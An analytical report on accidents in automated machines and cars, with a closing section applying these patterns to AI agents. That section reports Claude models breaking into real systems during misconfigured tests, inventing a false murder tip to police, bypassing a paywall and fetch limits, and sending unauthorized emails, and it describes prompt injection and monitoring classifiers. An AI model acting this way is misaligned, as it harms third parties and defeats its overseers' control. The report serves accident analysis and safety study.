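There is a reasonable case for this. Someone has to be responsible for the car, and only the driver is there to watch the road. Drivers get warnings in the manual and on the screen. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and going 27 mph over the limit, and she might have crashed even without BlueCruise. The system may also prevent crashes by keeping inattentive drivers in their lanes, and prevented crashes don't appear in accident files.

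Any safety benefit from partial automation is hard to detect. According to the NTSB, IIHS compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After adjusting for other differences, IIHS found no lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation.

It is also harder to hold drivers responsible for limits they don't know about. Ford's manual warns that cruise control isn't a collision avoidance system, but doesn't mention that it ignores stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. Many owners misjudge what their cars can do. In an IIHS survey covering three brands, 12 to 52 percent of owners, depending on the brand, were comfortable treating their partly automated car as fully self-driving. The difference between brands suggests design and marketing have a large effect. In April 2025, after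 the Xiaomi crash, Chinese regulators told carmakers not to exaggerate their systems' abilities in advertising.

A rule can settle who is legally responsible, but it doesn't make people better at watching. If thousands of drivers get the same instruction and a predictable share fail to follow it, a manufacturer can treat that share as a property of the system, like the failure rate of a sensor.

### Driver monitoring

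Better cameras and stricter rules are the most direct remedy. Euro NCAP, a European organization that rates car safety, sets tougher requirements for its top ratings than Ford's system met in 2024:

| | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks | Not counted | Alert after a total of 10 seconds in any 30 |
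| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds for repeated short looks |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

Under these rules, the last alert in the San Antonio crash would have come at least two seconds earlier, and the driver's short glances at the road would not have kept restarting the count for repeated looks away. Under the same rules, the phone itself should have triggered an alert in the Philadelphia crash.

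It is less certain whether the drivers would have responded. Two alerts had already failed to keep the San Antonio driver attentive, and the Philadelphia driver was drunk, which Ford's camera wasn't designed to detect. A camera also can't detect whether someone looking at the road is thinking about it. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require better monitoring on all new cars with partial automation and wants Ford to improve its system.

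Some engineers would rather keep drivers involved in steering than detect when they stop paying attention. Drivers pay more attention if the system lets them share the steering and holds the lane a little less precisely, according to a study the NTSB cites. This approach requires that loss of precision, and it doesn't work hands-free.

### Better alerts and more training

Alerts help people take over faster, but estimates of how much vary widely. Zhang and colleagues found that an alert saved an average of 0.58 seconds compared with no alert. A sound or vibration saved 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual alert, but that figure comes from five or fewer studies. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a much larger effect from alerts, a 64.7 percent reduction in takeover time.

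Even the larger figure would not have helped in the Ford crashes, because a car can't warn of something it hasn't detected. Longer-range sensors would help more than louder alarms. The Philadelphia car requested a collision warning at most 0.2 seconds before impact, and it isn't clear that the driver got it.

Training works best for skills that people rarely use. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train their pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly with unreliable airspeed, the two skills the Air France crew needed. Training is less likely to help with attention. The San Antonio driver had driven his car for more than 11,000 miles and understood how BlueCruise worked, and the NTSB hasn't found unfamiliarity to be a factor in any of the partial automation crashes it has investigated. Experience may even make drivers less attentive, since after many uneventful miles they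 come to think they don't need to watch.

### Relying less on the person

The remaining option is to make machines that need a person to step in less often. A US rule will require automatic emergency braking on most new cars from September 2029. The brakes must prevent a collision with a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and must at least activate at up to 90 mph.

The NTSB calculated the possible effect of this at about the speed of the San Antonio crash. A car going 74 mph would hit the Honda at about 39 mph if the brakes came on 146 feet away, the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to a study of US crashes, that lowers the risk of a serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent. Preventing drivers from using partial automation at speeds too high for the brakes to stop the car in time would reduce the risk further, without requiring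 anyone to pay attention.

Driverless cars remove the driver's role, so nobody in a Waymo can cause a crash by failing to watch the road. But nobody can step in either when the car drives past cones into a closed freeway lane, a mistake that most human drivers would have corrected. The same trade-off exists in aviation, where pilots saved the Lion Air 737 MAX the night before it crashed. Removing people therefore makes sense only once the machine's remaining errors are rarer than the errors people were catching, which seldom appear in accident records.

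## What share of accidents each cause explains

Most of the accidents in the last three sections had more than one cause, so it is hard to say what share each cause explains. Two counts of the causes of failures in computer-controlled systems produced very different results. Problems in how people and computers interacted account for 92 percent of deaths in one count, while most failures in the other come from flaws that existed before anyone used the system.

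### MacKenzie's count of deaths

In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie tried to count everyone in the world who had died in a computer-related accident by the end of 1992. His survey, first published in 1994, relied mainly on *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter that collected reports of computer failures, mostly from the English-language press. He read every issue and looked for an official inquiry or independent investigation into each death.

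He found 1,075 deaths, plus tens of British cancer patients who died after a computerized radiotherapy system gave them too little radiation. He classified each accident by its main computer-related cause. The shares below are calculated from his list and exclude the cancer patients, whom he put under human–computer interaction.

| Main cause | Deaths | Share | Share without the three largest disasters |
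|---|---|---|---|
| Physical failure or interference | 48 | 4% | 19% |
| Software error | 30 | 3% | 12% |
| Human–computer interaction | 988 | 92% | 66% |
| Too little information | 9 | 1% | 3% |

The three largest disasters killed 816 people. A sightseeing flight crashed in Antarctica in 1979, Soviet forces shot down a passenger jet in 1983, and US forces shot down another in 1988. MacKenzie classified all three under human–computer interaction, so the 92 percent figure depends heavily on them.

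The 3 percent for software is even less reliable. Of those 30 deaths, 28 happened in 1991, when a software error kept a US missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia. The engineer Eric Laithwaite objected in his review of the book (*Hi-tech, low tech, best tech*, Times Higher Education, 1996) that the real cause of those deaths was the people who ordered the missile's launch. Without those 28 deaths, software errors would account for two, both from the Therac-25.

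MacKenzie gave the total as 1,100 ± 1,000, because a stricter definition could cut it to about 100 and unreported cases could nearly double it. He also suspected that his list missed some software errors, since a bug leaves no broken part in the wreckage.

His largest category is much broader than handoff failures. It includes 11 live entry deaths involving robots and three people who died in an explosion after a typing error put the wrong chemical into a reactor. The cancer patients received too little radiation because staff applied a correction that the software had already made.

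### The British study of control systems

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), studied 34 incidents in which control systems had failed. It published the results in 1995 in a booklet called *Out of Control*, and HSE (2003) reissued it with the same analysis. The incidents included fatal crushing accidents, but also an acid spill and a drilling rig that tilted. For each one, HSE identified the stage of the system's life at which the main cause arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the percentages, from which the counts follow:

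| Stage | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning (entry into service) | 7 | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

The 34 incidents probably weren't a random sample, because HSE wanted case studies showing that people could have prevented obvious defects. Even a random sample of 34 would be too small to give precise shares. The 95 percent interval for specification's share would run from about 29 to 61 percent.

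### Why the two counts disagree

MacKenzie's categories mostly describe what went wrong at the time of the accident, so they tend to attribute it to whoever acted last. HSE instead looked at when the flaw entered the system.

The same event can be attributed to the last person to act or to whoever introduced the flaw. *What Went Wrong?*, a book on industrial accidents, gives an example. A plant had an alarm that sounded if the pressure in its firefighting water supply fell. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up, so the alarm didn't sound. The last person to act was whoever shut off the water, but the designers had introduced the flaw earlier by specifying an alarm for low pressure instead of one for a lost supply.

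Many of MacKenzie's human–computer interaction deaths may therefore be specification errors too. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) attributes most software problems to errors in working out what a system should do, and says that bad user interfaces usually reflect a poor understanding of the user's work. Jones's *Some Interdisciplinary Observations about Getting the "Right" Specification* similarly interprets MacKenzie's results as a problem with how designers divide tasks between people and machines. Developers may therefore have been responsible for more than the 3 percent of deaths attributed to software bugs.

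The studies also covered different events. A plane crash that makes the news may kill hundreds of people, and investigators can examine what its crew did. An industrial control system may run for hours without anyone touching it, and HSE counted each incident once, however many people it hurt.

A cause's share can depend heavily on which events are counted. The National Research Council reports that 242 US recalls of medical devices between 1992 and 1998 involved faulty software. In 192 of them (79 percent), changes made after the software's release had introduced the defect. HSE's figure for changes after commissioning is 20 percent. But recalls involve only products already on sale, and they don't require an accident.

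The reported share of incidents that involve computers can vary by a factor of 100 between databases. Thomas and Thimbleby (2018), in *Computer Bugs in Hospitals*, cite an Australian database in which computers played a part in 0.2 percent of reported health care incidents, and a US database of medication errors in which they played a part in almost 25 percent. Both databases relied on voluntary reports, and few clinicians are trained to recognize a computer problem.

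### Sixteen accidents and three causes

The following table covers 16 fatal accidents from earlier sections with enough detail to check for all three causes. A "yes" means the accident would probably not have killed anyone without that failure. Live entry is listed separately, so a missing fence alone does not count as a specification error.

| Accident | Deaths | Component fault | Specification error | Handoff failure |
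|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die-casting robot, 1984 (live entry) | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | 2 or more | Yes | Yes | No |
| Michigan molding robot, 2001 (live entry) | 1 | No | No | No |
| Turkish Airlines 1951, 2009 | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Air France 447, 2009 | 228 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fort Totten trains, 2009 | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Washington State forklift, 2015 (live entry) | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
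| Tesla, Williston, 2016 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ajin robot cell, 2016 (live entry) | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tesla, Mountain View, 2018 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | 189 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 2019 | 157 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ford, San Antonio, 2024 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ford, Philadelphia, 2024 | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
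| Xiaomi SU7, 2025 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

The table leaves out crashes in which the machine was present but probably not at fault, such as those in which someone else ran into a Waymo. It also leaves out crashes still under investigation. The number of Therac-25 deaths is uncertain. MacKenzie counts two, while the National Research Council says there were more than five.

Some of the answers are debatable. The Uber software's failure to recognize a pedestrian could count as a component fault. At Ajin, the sensor fault only gave the workers a reason to enter the cell. The train operator at Fort Totten and the Xiaomi driver both reacted quickly but had too little time. If handoff failures included only accidents that the person had a realistic chance to prevent, these two would be excluded and the number would fall from 13 to 11.

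The shares change far more when each accident can have only one cause:

| Counting rule | Component fault | Specification error | Handoff failure | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every cause | 7 (44%) | 14 (88%) | 13 (81%) | 1 (6%) |
| Count only the last failure | 1 (6%) | 1 (6%) | 13 (81%) | 1 (6%) |
| Count only the earliest flaw | 1 (6%) | 14 (88%) | 0 | 1 (6%) |
| Count a broken part if there was one, otherwise the last failure | 7 (44%) | 1 (6%) | 7 (44%) | 1 (6%) |

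Handoff failures explain 81 percent of these accidents if only the last failure in each accident is counted, which gives a result like MacKenzie's. If only the earliest flaw is counted, they explain none, a result like HSE's.

Counting deaths instead of accidents barely distinguishes the causes, because each cause contributed to at least 98 percent of the deaths in the table. Three airliner crashes account for about 95 percent of those deaths, and each crash had all three causes.

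These percentages describe only the accidents in this report, not autonomous machines in general. The accidents were chosen because they are well documented, and several also because they illustrate a particular cause. A selection with more factory deaths and fewer airliners would give different shares.

To estimate each cause's share of all accidents in a group, investigators would have to examine every accident, or a random sample, in similar depth. Layne's 41 robot deaths come close to covering a whole group, but many of the descriptions are too short to establish a cause. Western Australia's 53 mine summaries have more detail but cover only incidents the regulator chose to publicize. As *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) points out, accident statistics are of little use for choosing preventive measures unless someone has properly investigated the causes.

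### The claim that drivers cause 94 percent of crashes

Supporters of driverless cars often say that human drivers cause 94 percent of crashes. According to Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, the number comes from a 2015 NHTSA report on a survey of crashes, and a 1979 study found a similar 92.6 percent.

NHTSA's statistic on driver error counts only the last failure before a crash, and it would be high for almost any machine that a person operates. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article by a former adviser to the agency, quotes NHTSA's warning that the driver's error was "the last event in the crash causal chain" and was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash." Bad lighting or a badly designed road could have contributed to the same crash.

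The adviser also argues that automation shifts human error from the people who operate machines to the people who program them. In March 2023, for example, a driverless Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. Its software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where this one ended, and had rejected correct laser readings.

Still, Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes suggests that removing the driver can prevent many crashes. The 94 percent figure isn't good evidence for this, because it doesn't show how many of those crashes a computer would have avoided or how many new ones it would cause.

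### Blaming the nearest person

The researcher Madeleine Elish argues that people who share control with a machine can be blamed for accidents they could only partly control. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) applies the idea to robots.

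After a radiotherapy accident in Panama in 2001, prosecutors charged the therapists with criminal negligence for entering data incorrectly, although the system had accepted the invalid data without a warning, according to the National Research Council.

According to MacKenzie, the computer safety specialist Martyn Thomas suggested that investigators are more than twice as likely to blame a pilot for an air crash if the pilot died. This could be because investigators find it easier to blame people who can't defend themselves, or because pilots who make the worst mistakes are more likely to die.

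A comparison of two electronic health record systems provides better evidence that design contributes to human error. Thomas and Thimbleby report that clinicians made more than three times as many errors with one system as with the other on the same kinds of task. About 70 percent of the errors with the worse system would not have happened with the better one. An investigator who looked at only one of those errors might have blamed it on the clinician's carelessness.

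Elish's argument doesn't fit every case. The Ford driver in Philadelphia was drunk and speeding, so she deserves much of the blame, whatever the car's faults. Ajin itself pleaded guilty. At Fort Totten, the NTSB faulted the equipment and Metro, not the controllers.

### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow questions whether it makes sense to look for a main cause at all. In *Normal Accidents*, he describes two features that make a system prone to accidents. One is interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned. The other is tight coupling, where trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. He calls the resulting accidents normal because he expects them in any system with both features.

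The National Research Council illustrates this for software with an Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. The wheels skidded instead of turning, so the software did not detect that the pilot was trying to stop and prevented him from slowing down properly. The software worked as designed and the wheels behaved as wheels do on a wet surface, but together they led to a fatal accident.

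Nancy Leveson, an engineer who helped investigate the Therac-25, also argues that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that all work as designed. Unlike Perrow, she thinks engineers can prevent many of these accidents by designing controls for the whole system, including the people in it. Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, similarly distinguishes reliability from safety. A car that often fails to start is unreliable but may be safe. A reliable system can also be unsafe, as when an Uber test car with no reported fault killed a pedestrian.

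The Therac-25 illustrates Leveson's point even though its software had a bug. Leveson explains in *Safeware* that AECL built its earlier models around machines that hospitals had already used without computers, but designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. The bug was deadly because the new design lacked many of the older machines' interlocks.

The 16 accidents partly support Perrow and Leveson. Nine involved no component fault, and in the other seven the fault would not have killed anyone without a specification error or a handoff failure. But the accidents can still be classified, because a harmful interaction between working parts is usually a specification error in the system as a whole. The designers did not allow for that combination.

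### Why separate causes still matter

Separating the causes is still useful because they call for different remedies. SOE, a British engineering society, describes two similar incidents in which a machine started moving with an engineer inside. In one, the engineer thought the machine had stopped, but it was only pausing between movements. In the other, the engineer had opened a safety gate that should have kept the machine off, but the gate's interlock had failed. Regular interlock tests could have prevented the second incident but not the first, where the remedy was to lock out the power.

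Companies can do more than blame people for their mistakes. HSE describes human failure as "normal and predictable" and says they can manage it by changing conditions such as workload, time pressure and the design of controls. It accepts that some errors don't fit neatly into one category and may need several remedies.

Each cause's share is the largest fraction of accidents that a perfect remedy for that cause could have prevented, even when accidents can have several causes. In the table, perfect parts could have prevented up to seven of the 16 accidents, and perfect takeovers up to 13.

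The best remedy depends on how well it works and what it costs, as well as on how many accidents its cause explains. If better driver monitoring and training prevented 40 percent of the handoff failures, they would stop about five of the 13 accidents. If redundant sensors and regular tests caught 90 percent of the component faults, they would stop about six of the seven. Spending on handoffs therefore isn't necessarily the better choice, even though handoff failures caused more accidents.

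## Which accident patterns carry over to AI agents

Each accident pattern depends on a condition, such as a person having to watch something that almost never goes wrong, and not on hardware like brakes or altimeters. If the condition also holds for AI agents, the pattern should carry over to them.

| Pattern | Condition in machines | Do agents meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault | A part gives a false reading, nothing checks it, and the machine acts on it | Yes, when a tool, a data source or the description of the task is wrong |
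| Specification error | The design doesn't cover the situation | Yes, and probably more often, because each task comes with new instructions |
| Live entry | Someone works on or near equipment that can still move | Probably, but there is little direct evidence |
| Handoff failure | A person has to catch rare errors without enough time or attention | Yes, and researchers have measured this one best |

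None of the incidents below killed anyone. Most of the evidence comes from software development and from tests in 2026. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and that part covers only what the company looked for and chose to publish.

### Component faults: outages and false readings

An agent relies on an AI model, tools such as a web browser, and text that describes its task, and any of these can fail.

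The simplest failure is losing the model. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026) reports that on February 23, 2026, a fault that raised error rates in one model affected the company's app, its coding agent, its service for governments and two services for programmers. Anthropic had a fix in place after 51 minutes and declared the incident resolved an hour later. Losing the model is like having a dead sensor because the agent stops, but unlike most dead sensors, it stops many users' agents at the same time.

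A plausible wrong reading is more dangerous, as it was on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951. Claude models were also given plausible but false information in four cybersecurity tests, and in each they gained access to outside organizations' real systems. Their instructions were to carry out attacks in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the simulation to the open internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a company that helped run the tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

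The false description was only part of the cause. Anthropic later edited the record of one run to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, although in its reasoning it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. A correct description might therefore not have prevented these break-ins, unlike the Turkish Airlines crash, which a correct altimeter reading would have prevented. Anthropic notes that the models never went beyond trying to solve the exercise, and that some of them tried to stop. It considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything.

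The tests also lacked an independent barrier. Anthropic has since added a classifier, a program that detects when a model is trying to escape a test or has unexpectedly reached the internet. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier does a similar job to the hardware interlocks that AECL left out of the Therac-25, but it is software and could miss what its developers didn't foresee.

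Stale data can cause the same kind of accident without anything breaking. Suppose an agent reads a price list at the start of a task and uses it later, and people change the list at random times, on average once every eight hours. The agent's copy has a 1 percent chance of being out of date after five minutes and a 22 percent chance after two hours (1 − e^(−2/8)). Longer tasks make this fault more likely, unless the agent checks the list again before acting.

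### Specification errors: the limit nobody wrote down

Engineers can spend years specifying an aircraft, but an AI agent gets part of its specification with each new task, often in a few sentences. It then has to fill in whatever the writer took for granted.

In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms in general. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police.

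According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote in the form that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. The page didn't contain a description of the killer.

The tip was dated July 18. The police first learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

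The missing limit was a specification error, like the failure of Uber's software to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks. But a person with the same instructions would not have invented a witness statement, so the model was also at fault. Anthropic seems to agree, since it is changing its training to make such behavior less likely.

Component faults are harder to tell apart from specification errors in a trained model. Engineers can check a brake against its drawings, but no document lists a model's correct response to every web page. The false tip was a component fault if the model's design includes a general aim such as honesty, but a specification error if the design is only the written instructions, which did not rule it out.

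The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts them into four kinds:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool that fetches web pages

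Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

In a case that became public later that month, Claude was collecting public data for an internal statistics project at Anthropic. The state of Georgia charges a fee for some of its vote-count data, but an old version of a state website gave visitors an access token. Claude requested a token and got the data without paying, which nobody had asked it to do. It didn't reach the voter registration system or any individual's records, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026).

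These examples can't show how often agents ignore unwritten limits. Anthropic's monitoring of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, found that it circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions (single outputs from the model), according to hugobowne's summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. Even a rate of 0.01 percent would affect about one task in 100 if each task took 100 completions and the chance was the same for each. The true rate could be lower, or higher if the monitoring missed some cases.

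### Live entry: changing a system while an agent works on it

Editing a database or server while an AI agent is still changing it is like walking into a robot cell while the robot is running. This is probably common, because several people usually share such systems and nothing like the cell's fence marks off the part an agent is using. There are few clear public accounts of such accidents, perhaps because the results look like ordinary software errors.

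An AI agent can keep working while a person deals with what looks like a fault, as the forklift did when the worker at the bottling plant cleared its path. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database, deleting each original after copying it. After 6,000 records, an engineer who doesn't know about the job notices the old database shrinking. She thinks something is destroying it and restores last night's backup. The agent continues from record 6,001. The first 6,000 customers are now in both databases and may be billed twice.

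If she had pressed a stop button instead, she would have left 6,000 records in one database and 4,000 in the other. A robot arm that stops halfway through a movement is usually harmless as long as it stays stopped, but a half-finished change to a database can be worse than finishing the change or never starting it.

Database engineers avoid half-finished changes by using transactions, which apply a whole set of changes or none of them. A transaction can't take back emails that the agent has already sent to the first 6,000 customers. "Stop" could therefore mean freezing, finishing the current step or undoing everything so far, and whoever sets up the task has to choose one in advance. People also have to know which one they are getting. The mine workers whose trucks drove off as they boarded had mistaken a waiting truck for one that was safely shut down.

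Agents can also keep going when they should stop. One of the four break-ins, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek, that session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget. The budget happened to serve as an emergency stop. The model treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87 percent of its recorded reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in 1 percent.

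Newer models seem less prone to destructive actions. In one set of tests of Anthropic's coding agent, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18 to 25 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 percent for Opus 4.6, according to hugobowne's summary. The testers wrote the beginning of the model's response, which can push a model toward bad behavior, so these figures are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how often destructive actions happen in ordinary use.

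### Handoff failures: approving more than anyone can judge

Many agents ask a person to approve certain actions. This safeguard depends on the person noticing a bad request. A high approval rate would not prove that the safeguard has failed, since most requests may be harmless.

Code review provides the best data. Before a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, becomes part of the software, a colleague is supposed to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

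The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI wrote about 90 percent of them. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
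| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed also rose, from 11 percent to 32 percent, so the number without human review grew roughly ninefold.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but gave about twice as many approvals without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, and they quickly approved most of the extra work.

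Other studies suggest this company isn't unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations with AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. For a group the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

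Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46 percent for other changes. AI-written code therefore can't fully explain the decline, unless much of it went undetected.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI-generated pull requests in open-source GitHub projects get no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that do take place. An accident investigator would worry more about the pattern reported in *On Autopilot?* (2026). When people work with AI, changes from those who have contributed little to a project get faster approval and less scrutiny than changes from its core members. The opposite is true of changes written without AI.

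According to NDTV, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking permission, and in rare cases sent unauthorized emails to complete a task.

### Less review, but no more reverts

He and colleagues found that the share of the company's pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, whereas one would expect it to rise if people were approving bad code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same code repository than a new feature.

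Reviewers had too much work of every kind, but they didn't treat AI's work more carelessly than other work. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They also received about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging, the step that adds a change to the software.

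One explanation is that the code is good and that AI review catches most of what people used to catch. If so, the company resembles the airlines, whose accident rates fell even as pilots had less to do.

But a revert happens only after someone notices a mistake, and fewer people were looking for one. Reverts also miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, as He and colleagues point out. The company had newer code than most and no limits on its AI budget, so the results might be worse elsewhere.

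Revert rates are also bad at detecting the rare, severe errors that matter most for safety. If one change in 100,000 caused a disaster, a sample of 196,212 would contain about two such changes, and the revert rate would barely change. Boeing's review of its early altimeter cases had the same weakness, because pilots had coped each time. The study is good evidence that everyday code quality didn't get much worse, but it can't rule out an accident like the one near Amsterdam.

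### How agents differ from machines

Agents that run on the same model share its flaws, just as all Waymo cars share the flaws in their software. An AI reviewer that runs on the same model may therefore miss the agent's errors. Suppose an agent makes an error in one change out of 100 and a reviewer catches 90 percent of these errors, so one change in 1,000 goes through with an error. If half of the errors come from misunderstandings that the reviewer shares, and it misses all of those but catches 90 percent of the rest, about one change in 180 goes through with an error. A human reviewer who is slower and misses more errors could still be useful, because they would miss different ones.

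Many copies of an agent can also cause an incident together. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), OpenAI confirmed an incident in September 2026 in which a large group of agents had reportedly taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. Each of Anthropic's four break-ins involved only one copy.

Web pages can contain an attacker's instructions, which could trick an agent with access to private data into leaking it (Willison, 2026). Accident rates for machines mostly rest on the assumption that dangerous conditions arise by chance, as with the ice crystals that blocked Air France 447's airspeed probes. But an attacker who finds a weakness that ordinary use would trigger once in ten million tasks may be able to trigger it on every attempt. A clean record under ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that an agent will be safe when someone is trying to cause harm.

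AI agents sometimes work around a restriction that blocks their task, unlike a robot stopped by a light curtain, which doesn't look for another way to reach the part. Anthropic calls most of the cases in its October report "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete its task as given. The closest thing in the accident record is the experienced worker who goes around a safety rail to clear a jam.

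Barriers for agents should therefore block the harmful result rather than just one route to it. Deleting a password from the agent's environment is safer than telling the agent not to use it. A website that charges for data has to check for payment on every way of accessing it, including old ones.

A robot arm can hurt only people within a few meters, but an AI agent with internet access can affect people anywhere. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it live internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. The model had been told to hack and its cybersecurity safeguards were off,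 so this rate isn't an estimate for an office assistant. The institute and Anthropic have since stopped giving models live internet access in such tests.

### Logs, rehearsals and undo

In some ways, agents are easier to make safe than machines. Companies can keep a complete record of what an agent read, wrote and did, whereas the records of many robot deaths in Layne's study are only a sentence or two long.

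After the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work, which nobody could do for the history of a country's factory robots. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records, about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The records help only if someone checks the right ones. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a set of runs that also had internet access, so the January break-in wasn't discovered until August. The false murder tip went unreported for 81 days. Claude did the second stage of the larger search, so it could have overlooked any behavior that it and the agents under review both tend to excuse.

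Developers can also test an agent on a copy of the real system. A test database costs almost nothing to replace, unlike a car destroyed in a crash test. But all four break-ins happened during what were meant to be tests, and testing this way depends on the copy being properly isolated.

The third advantage is that people can undo many of an agent's actions. A company can revert a code change in minutes, but it can't unsend an email or recover a leaked secret, and if an agent's action hurts someone, reversing it may not help. This suggests letting agents work freely when their actions can be fully undone and requiring human approval for everything else. Reviewers would then have fewer requests to judge, which should also reduce handoff failures.

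### Testing Cummings's lessons from self-driving cars

Cummings, who doubted in 2021 that driverless cars could learn enough from examples, later served as a safety adviser at NHTSA. In an IEEE Spectrum article, she drew five lessons for other kinds of AI. She argued that driving software and language models both use patterns in past data to guess what comes next. She wrote the article before agents were in wide use, so the incidents of 2026 are a fair test of her lessons.

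1. **Automation replaces the operator's mistakes with the programmer's.** The false murder tip supports this, since the mistake was partly in instructions that someone wrote in advance. But "coding", her word for where the new mistakes happen, is too narrow for agents, whose problems have come from training, instructions and badly configured tests.

2. **AI fails in ways that are hard to predict.** Her example is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models. It would have been just as hard to predict that a model would invent a murder witness. Still, Anthropic could sort its cases into four kinds, most of them forms of persistence, so testers can look for the general pattern even if they can't foresee the next example. One of her supporting claims has not held up for Waymo. She wrote that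 self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, but Waymo has had about half as many that cause injury.

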